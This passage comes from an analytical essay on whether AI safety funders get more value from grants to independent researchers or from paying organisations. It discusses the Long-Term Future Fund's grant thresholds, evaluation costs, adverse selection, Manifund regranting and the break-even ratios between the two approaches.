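| Before the hiring | 3.6 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| After the hiring | 2.5 | 6.2 | 2.5 |

The hiring has raised the organisations from 1.4 times as productive as the independents to 2.5 times, although nobody's output has changed. Because the break-even ratio is 1.7, a funder comparing the two groups would choose independents before the hiring and organisations after it.

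Keeping people in the group where they started removes the distortion but makes it harder to assign credit. If Cunningham does excellent work at Anthropic, some of it may result from the earlier grants and some from Anthropic's staff and equipment. Crediting all of it to the grants would bias the comparison toward independent research as much as ignoring it would bias the comparison toward organisations.

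Selection can also work the other way, because some independents could easily get a job but prefer not to. Comparing them with the average employee would make independence look better than it is for most people.

### Research that may do harm

Counting papers or users is a useful way to compare research only if more is better. LTFF's managers weren't sure of that even for their own grants. When people asked for assurances that the fund wouldn't support harmful work, the managers who replied said they couldn't give strong ones, though Zhang thought they were probably more pessimistic or uncertain than the fund's typical manager.

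Thiergart and MacDiarmid, for example, were preparing to publish research on steering a language model by adding numbers to its activations. The technique might make models safer, but it might also make them more useful as products and so speed up the development of more powerful AI. Zhang guessed that funding the research was right, but admitted that the managers often found such decisions difficult.

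Small disagreements can change the sign of an estimate. Suppose one evaluator gives a project a 70% chance of doing 10 points of good and a 30% chance of doing 20 points of harm. Its expected value is 1 point. If another evaluator puts the chance of harm at 40%, the expected value is −2. They couldn't settle the disagreement by counting citations, because a widely used method would have many whether it helped or hurt.

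Evaluators also disagree about whether work on sparse autoencoders is a good use of researchers' time. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in this kind of interpretability "misguided", according to Transformer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tests whether the method beats random baselines, cites a March 2025 report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team described negative results and gave the research lower priority. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a comparison of techniques for controlling which language a model answers in. A simpler technique scored 84.5 and one using sparse autoencoders scored 42.3, though the two were applied to different layers. They also describe useful applications, and conclude that the method's value depends on the task and on what it is compared with.

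This complicates the senior researcher's argument for Anthropic's paper. The paper was more convincing and drew more people into work on sparse autoencoders, which counts strongly in its favour if they turn out to be useful for safety, but against it if they turn out to be mostly a dead end. Even a member of the independent team had doubts by 2024. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that Anthropic's later, larger autoencoder had almost the same design as both teams' earlier ones, and argues that the technique fails to find the specific features a safety researcher might be looking for.

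It isn't clear which setting produces more harmful research. Companies can put a result into products quickly, which magnifies harm as well as benefit. Critics also worry that companies' safety work helps them build more powerful systems. An independent researcher, though, may publish something dangerous because no colleague was there to object.

### Ways to compare the settings anyway

A funder can start by agreeing on exchange rates between outputs before seeing who produced what. The quality-adjusted research year is one such rate, for researchers' time. Suppose $300,000 buys one paper and six forum posts from independents, or three papers from a nonprofit. The independents are the better buy if a post is worth more than a third of a paper. People may never agree on the exact rate, but they may all agree on whether it is above a third. The comparison also requires a complete list of outputs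 and costs from both settings. The surveys and models described earlier supply some possible rates, but nobody seems to have applied them to such a list.

Blind pairwise rating avoids fixed rates. Each rater sees two outputs without the authors' names and picks the more valuable. A standard model then converts the choices into values:

chance that A is preferred to B = value of A ÷ (value of A + value of B)

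If raters prefer the organisation's work 75% of the time, the model assigns it three times the value. This can mislead because it treats agreement among raters as a measure of how much better the work is. If every rater thinks A is 5% better than B, they all prefer A, and the model gives it an infinite advantage. It is safer to ask raters how many times as valuable A is as B, and to let them answer that either output is worse than nothing.

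Hiding the authors is difficult in a small field, because most people who could judge *Towards Monosemanticity* would recognise it. Someone could rewrite each output as a one-page summary of its claims and evidence, but that would also remove the clear writing and interactive displays that are part of what Anthropic paid for. The cost is manageable. A hundred outputs, each compared ten times, make 500 pairs, which would cost $25,000 at half an hour per pair and $100 an hour. In Sempere's experiment, six researchers compared grants in pairs, but they knew who the recipients were.

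Retrospective reviews examine what came of old grants. A fair review needs every grant in a period, including the failures, along with each recipient's other funding and an estimate of what they would have done without the grant. It needs the same for an organisation's projects, including those it abandoned. LTFF's managers said in 2023 that they were working on retrospective evaluations of their training grants, with outside groups to reduce bias. Outsiders can't do a fair review from the published grant reports alone, because between May 2023 and March 2024, 25 grantees who received $790,251 asked for anonymity, and another 13 who received $529,819 asked not to appear at all. Even the public entries need checking. For example, Zhang and colleagues discuss sparse autoencoders under the description of an unrelated grant that Smith received in January 2022.

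Such a review gets harder with time. EA Funds announced that LTFF's managers have stepped back, and they may never have written down some of what they knew about applicants. A review may also be of little use in judging future grants. Giving What We Can decided it couldn't rely on its evaluation of LTFF to judge the Transformative AI Fund, because the new fund has a different team and scope.

Who pays for the review also matters. In a discussion of Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp, Habryka argued that people rarely make strong negative public statements about whoever is paying them. Another commenter wanted Arb to add up the value of alumni's research, and one of the camp's organisers agreed that this was reasonable but said it would take much more work.

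Comparing applicants just above and just below the bar, as Sempere suggested for fellowships, deals with selection better than any of these. The two groups should be similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the money. Researchers would need the original scores and decisions, and would have to track down rejected applicants. LTFF's changing threshold allows a variation on this design. It rose at the end of 2022 and several more times in 2023, peaked around September, and had fallen back to about its early 2023 level by spring 2024. Applicants of similar quality therefore got different decisions depending on when they applied. But other funders were also short of money for part of that time, so the application date may have affected more than LTFF's decision.

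In early 2023 LTFF received about 90 applications a month, or 1,080 a year. If a tenth were close to the threshold, there would be 54 people a year on each side of it. With σ = 2, the standard error of each group's average research value would be about as large as the average itself. The study could still compare how many people in each group were doing alignment research two years later. If 60% of the funded applicants and 40% of the others were, the difference would be just over two standard errors.

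That would show what a grant achieves compared with no grant, for applicants near the threshold. It wouldn't show what the same people would have done in a job. To learn that, a funder could work with nonprofits that have two nearly equal finalists for one post. A coin toss would decide who gets the job, and the funder would offer the other a grant. Researchers would then follow both for several years and divide each person's output by its full cost, counting people who turned down the grant as part of the grant group. Nobody seems to have tried this. Detecting a 1.7-fold difference in typical output would take about 115 pairs. No single alignment nonprofit is likely to hire that many people in a year, but several together might.

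## Where does the next dollar go further, and what does choosing the recipient cost?

Even a randomized trial would only show results for the researchers who took part. A funder with new money needs to know who would be funded next. The best projects usually get money first, so an extra donation pays for something lower on the list. In 2023 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund warned that donors sometimes imagine they are paying for a charity's average work, or even its best.

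### LTFF's next grants in 2023

Between March 2022 and March 2023, LTFF received 878 applications and made 263 grants, which averaged $34,600. Until November 2022, an application needed an average score of about 2.0 from the managers. The threshold then rose to 2.5, and by August 2023 it was 2.9. By the fund's ratings, 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022 would have fallen below the 2.5 threshold. In mid-2023, the fund also put about 40% of passing grants on hold.

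To show donors what their money would add, the managers sorted six months of applications by score and worked out how far down the list each budget would go. This exercise produced the hypothetical grants they published, including the $75,000 one used earlier as a breakeven grant.

| Budget for six months | A grant the fund would add at that level | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | A year of independent research on how very capable narrow AI systems fail, by a highly recommended computer science PhD in a cheap area | $55,000 |
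| $1 million | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety | $7,500 |
| $5 million | Nine months for a gifted master's graduate to work with a senior researcher | $75,000 |
| $7.5 million | A year of theoretical research by a PhD whose earlier training grant led to no substantial results | $85,000 |
| $10 million | Six months for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research at a notable institution | $40,000 |

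The 2.9 threshold fell between the $1 million and $5 million budgets. A donor could not have bought more work from the first researcher in the table, because LTFF would have funded that researcher on almost any budget. With much more money, LTFF would also have funded the researcher in the fourth row, who costs $30,000 more and has a weaker record.

The examples don't consistently favour either setting, and at least in these examples, how strong the person was mattered more than where they worked. The $100,000 budget also included $40,000 for a senior contractor at a leading safety institution, while the junior engineer at another institution appears only in the $10 million budget.

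Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, said a common type of borderline applicant was a student about to graduate, or a recent graduate, from a top university who wanted to do independent research but whose proposal the managers didn't find compelling. Sometimes a mentor was keen on the project but the fund's managers and advisers were not. Zhang thought the median application of this kind was a little below the 2.5 bar and just above the 2.0 one. To judge an extra donation to LTFF at that time, a donor should have compared a nonprofit's next hire with applicants like these, not with Alexander Turner and his $220,000 stipend.

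Organisations also have less productive uses for money. In the Long-Term Future Fund session of 2020, one manager guessed that even nonprofits with enough money could produce 10% to 20% more if they invested twice as much in their staff, for example by paying for assistants or homes near the office. If so, each added dollar would achieve only a tenth to a fifth as much as a dollar they already spend on staff.

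The value of the next dollar can also change within weeks. At the end of August 2023, Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, and Linch Zhang appealed for donations in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023). Parikh guessed that $100 was as useful to the fund then as $140 would be three months later. By 13 September, LTFF had about $3.3 million in new money, including matching funds. That was enough for every project on the $1 million list and about half of those that the $5 million budget would add, and Zhang no longer thought the fund was very short of money.

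### The price of a decision

If an evaluator's time costs $100 an hour, spending ten hours on a $50,000 grant costs $1,000, or 2% of the grant. Spending sixty hours on a $1 million grant costs $6,000, or 0.6%. The larger grant gets six times as much evaluation time, but the evaluation costs less than a third as much as a percentage of the grant.

The real figures are similar. Linch and calebp report that EA Funds spent about $700,000 on operations in one year, or 2% of the $35 million it paid out across four funds. They suggested that LTFF's donors should cover $400,000 a year, or 3.3% of the $12 million that LTFF paid out in 2022. Between 60% and 80% of the operating money went on payments, legal work, technology and similar services, and much less on judging applications. Some evaluators earned $60 an hour and many volunteered, so these figures understate the true cost. Other donors paid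 the operating costs, so donors to the funds didn't see them. Good Ventures' *EA Funds* (2025) records another $602,000 from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, for operating expenses.

Staff time gives a second estimate. In Linch (2023), *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, one LTFF manager estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff, and guessed that one Open Philanthropy team made 350 to 450 with seven or eight people. The table assumes a 2,000-hour year and uses the middle of each range. Its grant sizes come from the discussion of *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, where a participant compared the two funders' 2022 AI safety grants.

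| | LTFF | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours per grant made | 12 | 38 |
| Cost at $100 an hour | $1,200 | $3,750 |
| Share of the median grant | 6.3% of $19,000 | 1.6% of $239,000 |
| Share of the average grant | 3.2% of $38,000 | 0.3% of $1.3 million |

The second column is rougher because the staff figures cover a team that funded community building, while the grant sizes cover all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety work. The hours also include rejected applications and everything else the staff did, which helps explain why LTFF's 12 hours are so far above the roughly one hour per grant that Sempere reported.

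On these figures, choosing individuals adds roughly three to five percentage points to the cost of a grant. That is small compared with the difference in the Bay Area example, where a year of research cost 1.7 times as much at the nonprofit.

Applying also takes applicants' time. If each of LTFF's 878 applicants spent ten hours on the form, together they spent 33 hours per grant awarded, nearly three times as long as the staff did. Waiting for a decision can cost them more than applying. LTFF's median response took about a month, but in September 2023 Linch put the average at about two. Without other work, an applicant on $60,000 a year would lose $10,000 in income over two months.

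LTFF kept its costs low by relying on people who had other main jobs, which caused part of the delay. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that people found it hard to juggle the two, and that accepting applications all year made this worse. Paying for more evaluator time might have saved applicants more than it cost donors.

### Whether people or organisations are easier to judge

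In the online discussion about funding people or projects, one participant thought it quite easy to tell within an hour how promising someone is. Evaluating a whole organisation seemed harder to them, at least when nobody could measure its results. They added that a donor who supports one person can see more exactly what the money does.

Another participant described giving several thousand dollars at a time, unasked, to friends who were short of money while doing important work. Most of these friends later won large grants or contracts from well-respected organisations. The donor knew things about them that no application form would show. But this is one person's account of their own successes, and some of the friends might have done as well without the gifts.

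A third participant believed the opposite about most small donors, meaning those who give up to $200,000 a year and spend less than five hours a week on it. In their view, such a donor can easily find an organisation that is acceptably likely to be effective, but picking exceptional individuals is difficult and error-prone.

The two sides are partly describing different donors. Someone with talented friends in the field is better placed to judge people than a stranger to it. The two sides also set different standards, comparing an acceptable organisation with an exceptional person, who is much harder to find. A fair test would ask the same donor to find both an exceptional organisation and an exceptional individual.

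In the Long-Term Future Fund session, Oliver Habryka said the managers couldn't evaluate a new organisation well enough to justify giving it $1 million a year, or even $500,000. He said their process worked well for small projects, and for established organisations that other evaluators had already looked into. Adam Gleave agreed that the process wasn't thorough enough for large grants, but thought the fund could eventually take them on, perhaps with a separate team.

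LTFF could judge individuals more easily partly because it demanded less certainty about them. If a manager is wrong about a person, the fund loses perhaps $50,000. A funder that makes twenty such grants and is right half the time gets about ten good ones, while a single $1 million grant either succeeds or fails. But the twenty grants take 200 hours to evaluate, at ten hours each, compared with 60 for the large one. Spreading the money also doesn't protect against a mistake that affects every decision, such as overrating a whole line of research.

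A participant in the *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* discussion suggested that a well-known organisation might get $1 million from Open Philanthropy more easily than an individual could get $10,000 from LTFF. Both grants need similar paperwork, and funders tend to trust a familiar name. Another participant thought the difference depended on whether funders knew the applicant. That seems right, though organisations have more ways of becoming known.

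### Applicants whom others have turned down

A funder who finds a promising unfunded project should ask why nobody else has funded it. Suppose 100 people apply to one fund and half of them would do good work. The fund accepts 80% of the good applicants and 30% of the weak ones, so 73% of its grantees are good. A second fund with the same acceptance rates then considers the 45 rejected applicants, only 10 of whom are good. Even if its mistakes are independent of the first fund's, only 43% of its grantees will be good.

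This is adverse selection. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023), by Linchuan Zhang, describes real, anonymised cases. One academic proposed a supposedly new line of safety research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang it was a common one. Another applicant had produced nothing with an earlier grant and never explained why. Some donors told an LTFF manager they had funded projects because they were confident LTFF would do so more slowly, when LTFF had already rejected several of those projects.

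Caution also has a downside. Zhang once began investigating a few warning signs in an applicant's history, but another funder funded the applicant first, apparently without the same checks. Zhang later became reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true.

Austin Chen of Manifund replied that missing a great project matters more than funding poor ones. He imagined 100 projects in which one does 1,000 points of good, four do 100 points of harm each and the rest do nothing. Funding all of them gains 600 points. But if two projects do 1,000 points of good each and three do 1,000 points of harm each, funding everything loses 1,000 points. Chen thinks the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm. Jeff Kaufman was less sure, because a grantee who handles dangerous information badly can do far more damage than a wasted grant would.

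Funders can reduce the problem by checking with one another, but this takes time. Chen thought checking was worthwhile for grants above about $50,000, and said Manifund had done it for 2 of its first 20 or so grants. If a check takes two people an hour each at $100 an hour, it adds 4% to the cost of a $5,000 grant and 0.02% to the cost of a $1 million one.

Adverse selection is less of a worry when the recipient has never asked anyone for money, because no other funder has turned them down. This helps donors who find individuals through friends. By contrast, a nonprofit that has spent two years trying to raise money has probably met most of the field's funders, and some may have turned it down.

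### Giving experts a budget

Manifund tries to use private knowledge of this kind through regranting, which means giving selected experts a budget to spend on grants of their choice. Manifund (2025) describes budgets of $100,000 or more, and grants of $5,000 to $50,000 that can reach the recipient in under a week. Manifund prefers small recipients whom larger funders haven't noticed, and ideally wants each expert to spend at least five hours a month on the work.

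If a regrantor spends five hours a month on the work, at $100 an hour, that time costs $6,000 a year. According to Manifund (2026), 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, about $154,000 each, so their time would add 3.9%. Donors also contribute 5% towards Manifund's costs. The total is roughly 9%, so regranting isn't a cheap way to choose recipients, but it may find people whom a central office would miss.

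Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. The professional has already funded the best projects they know of, while a newcomer with different contacts has a new set of projects to choose from. By the same argument, the newcomer's second $100,000 will probably do less good than the first.

Joel Becker, an early regrantor, promised about $51,000 to eight projects. In *some fun lessons i learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker wrote of expecting returns to fall faster for one regrantor than for a central fund, because one person hears of fewer opportunities. Becker had expected a large professional network to be an advantage, but only one of the eight grants came from asking those contacts for recommendations. But three of the recipients would not have asked for money without Becker's encouragement.

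If Becker is right, a regranting programme should grow by adding regrantors. Manifund's plan for a $5 million programme partly does this, with 20 new budgets of $50,000 each, but it would also give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each.

The best-known success is Timaeus, which received its initial funding of $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023. It later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treats that initial funding like a share in a company and calculates that it has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the whole regranting programme has spent.

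Comparing one success with all the spending is a fair way to judge grants when most are likely to fail. But this calculation measures how much another funder later paid, so the result would be the same even if Resolution spent the $160 million badly. The calculation also leaves out the chance that Timaeus would have found its first $143,000 elsewhere.

A smaller grant is easier to connect to research. Manifund gave Joseph Bloom, the interpretability researcher whom LTFF also supported in 2023, $25,000 for six months of independent work. In that time, Bloom released SAE Lens, a software library for sparse autoencoders, and worked with Google DeepMind on a related project. Bloom now leads work on model transparency at UK AISI. Because two funders paid for Bloom's year of work, neither can take full credit for the results.

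### Who would have done the work anyway?

Linch and calebp list the objection that, by supporting a community of people who live on small grants, a fund may draw talented people away from technology, policy or academia, where they could have achieved more. If someone takes a grant instead of a job at an alignment nonprofit, the loss is easier to see, but so is a possible gain, because the nonprofit can hire somebody else.

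In this invented example, a nonprofit has two good candidates, Ana and Ben, but money for only one post. Ana would do 10 points of research in the post, and Ben would do 7. Without it, Ana would do 8 points independently, and Ben would leave the field.

| What the funder does | Ana | Ben | Total | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, employed | 0 | 10 | none |
| Gives Ana a $156,760 grant | 8, independent | 7, employed | 15 | 3.2 |
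| Pays $268,640 for a second post | 10, employed | 7, employed | 17 | 2.6 |

The personal grant makes Ana slightly less productive but still yields a higher total, because it frees a post for Ben. If the nonprofit already had the money to hire them both, the total would be 17 without any new funding. If Ana then left to take a grant, the total would fall to 15, unless the nonprofit found a third good candidate. Personal grants therefore look better when good people outnumber jobs, as Bergal and others thought they did in 2020, than when organisations are struggling to hire.

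For both independent and institutional research, what a dollar buys also depends on whether another funder would have paid for the work. In September 2023, an LTFF manager who also worked at Open Philanthropy estimated that about 10% of LTFF's stronger applicants had applied to Open Philanthropy too. But Linch and calebp thought each of the LTFF grants they highlighted had a fairly high chance of being funded elsewhere in some form. Those grants included ones to MATS and a Cambridge research group, the sort of recipients that attract other donors. Most individuals probably had fewer alternatives.

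Suppose a nonprofit has a 50% chance of getting the money for a post from another funder, and a grantee has a 10% chance. Each extra year of research then costs about $537,000 at the Bay Area nonprofit and about $174,000 through the grant, and the break-even ratio rises from 1.7 to 3.1. If both had the same chance of other funding, the ratio would stay at 1.7.

When a dollar replaces another donor's dollar, the other donor usually spends theirs on something else. If that next project is 60% as good, the field keeps 60% of the benefit, but this calculation counts none of it. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* also points out that funders are being uncooperative if they all try to avoid overlap by waiting to be the last donor.

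Donations to LTFF itself show how much this can matter. Before August 2023, an extra dollar from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to cut its own grant to EA Funds by a dollar. Open Philanthropy then switched to giving $2 for every $1 that others donated, up to a limit. If v is the value of Open Philanthropy's other uses of a dollar, with an LTFF dollar set at 1, each public dollar gained

3 − 2v

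A matched dollar to LTFF did as much good as three unmatched dollars if the matching money would otherwise have done nothing, and only as much as one if that money would have done just as much good elsewhere. If it would have done half as much good elsewhere, a donor should have preferred another recipient only if that recipient was at least twice as good as LTFF.

A nonprofit can help a prospective donor by showing them two budgets, one with the donation and one without. If both fund the same number of researchers, the donation isn't buying another year of research and may only be saving the nonprofit some fundraising.

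### When money is scarce and when it is plentiful

Until 2023, alignment funders mostly complained of a shortage of good people and projects. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* reported that money had become the scarcer resource within a month or two, so training and recruitment grants made much less sense to funders. In the discussion, someone at FAR.AI said they would still rather hire a strong candidate than have that person earn money and donate it, but that the choice was getting closer.

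By 2026 the big funders had far more money. LTFF closed in August. In EA Funds' announcement, Parikh said that other funders now made many of the same kinds of grant and that the managers had other work that seemed more valuable. Parikh was also tired of the legal difficulty of unusual grants, including those to individuals, and many of these grants took a disproportionate amount of time. About $2.8 million of the fund's balance was to go to existing applicants and other projects, and about $0.9 million to the new Transformative AI Fund.

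The new fund has a full-time team. It expects grants above $300,000 to be rare and doesn't foresee any above about $1 million. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to the money people intend to give away. It is betting that this money will outgrow the supply of organisations able to use it, and that small grants now will help create more of them.

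An evaluator's time is worth more when money is plentiful. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate AI safety grants, and expected them to direct more than $1 billion during the year. At the middle of that range, this is about $11,000 per working hour. The $50,000 grant that took ten hours to evaluate works out to $5,000 per hour, and the $1 million grant that took sixty hours to nearly $17,000. If the funder has money it can't otherwise spend well, the small grant has to do 3.3 times as much good per dollar as the large one to be an equally good use of the evaluator's time.

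The amount a funder can grant per hour of evaluation depends more on the size of the grant than on the kind of recipient. If a $156,760 grant for a year of independent research takes ten hours to evaluate, the funder grants almost $16,000 per hour of evaluation. Funders short of staff could therefore make grants to individuals larger and longer, or give the money to regrantors.

People with grantmaking experience disagree about how serious the shortage of evaluators is. The former Coefficient Giving grantmaker regularly saw plausible proposals wait too long, or fail, because nobody had time to evaluate them. Parikh doubts that evaluator hours are the main obstacle to spending billions well, and puts more weight on noticing important ideas that others have missed. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* supports Parikh's emphasis with an example. Moving $1 million from an ordinary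 project to a new one ten times as good gains 18 times as much as moving it to one 1.5 times as good.

A small grant to someone who might start an organisation is also worth more when money is plentiful. Suppose a $50,000 grant has a 2% chance of leading to an organisation that spends $15 million over several years. If money is plentiful and funders' next-best use of the $15 million is half as good, the organisation adds the equivalent of $7.5 million, and the grant's expected contribution is $150,000. If money is scarce and the next-best use is 95% as good, the expected contribution falls to $15,000, less than a third of the grant.

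The bet could fail if there are too few good founders. EA Funds accepts that they are hard to find but argues that more people would try if early funding were reliable. Participants in the 2023 discussion disagreed about whether abundant funding would help. One thought $100 billion a year would speed up alignment research even if much of it were wasted, because cancer research is inefficient but still achieves more than 300 perfectly coordinated people could. Another replied that government money on that scale would fill the field with projects that were about alignment in name only, and that the people running them would then set the standards for everyone else. The second participant added that cancer researchers can use clinical trials to find out which ideas work, while alignment researchers have no test as reliable.
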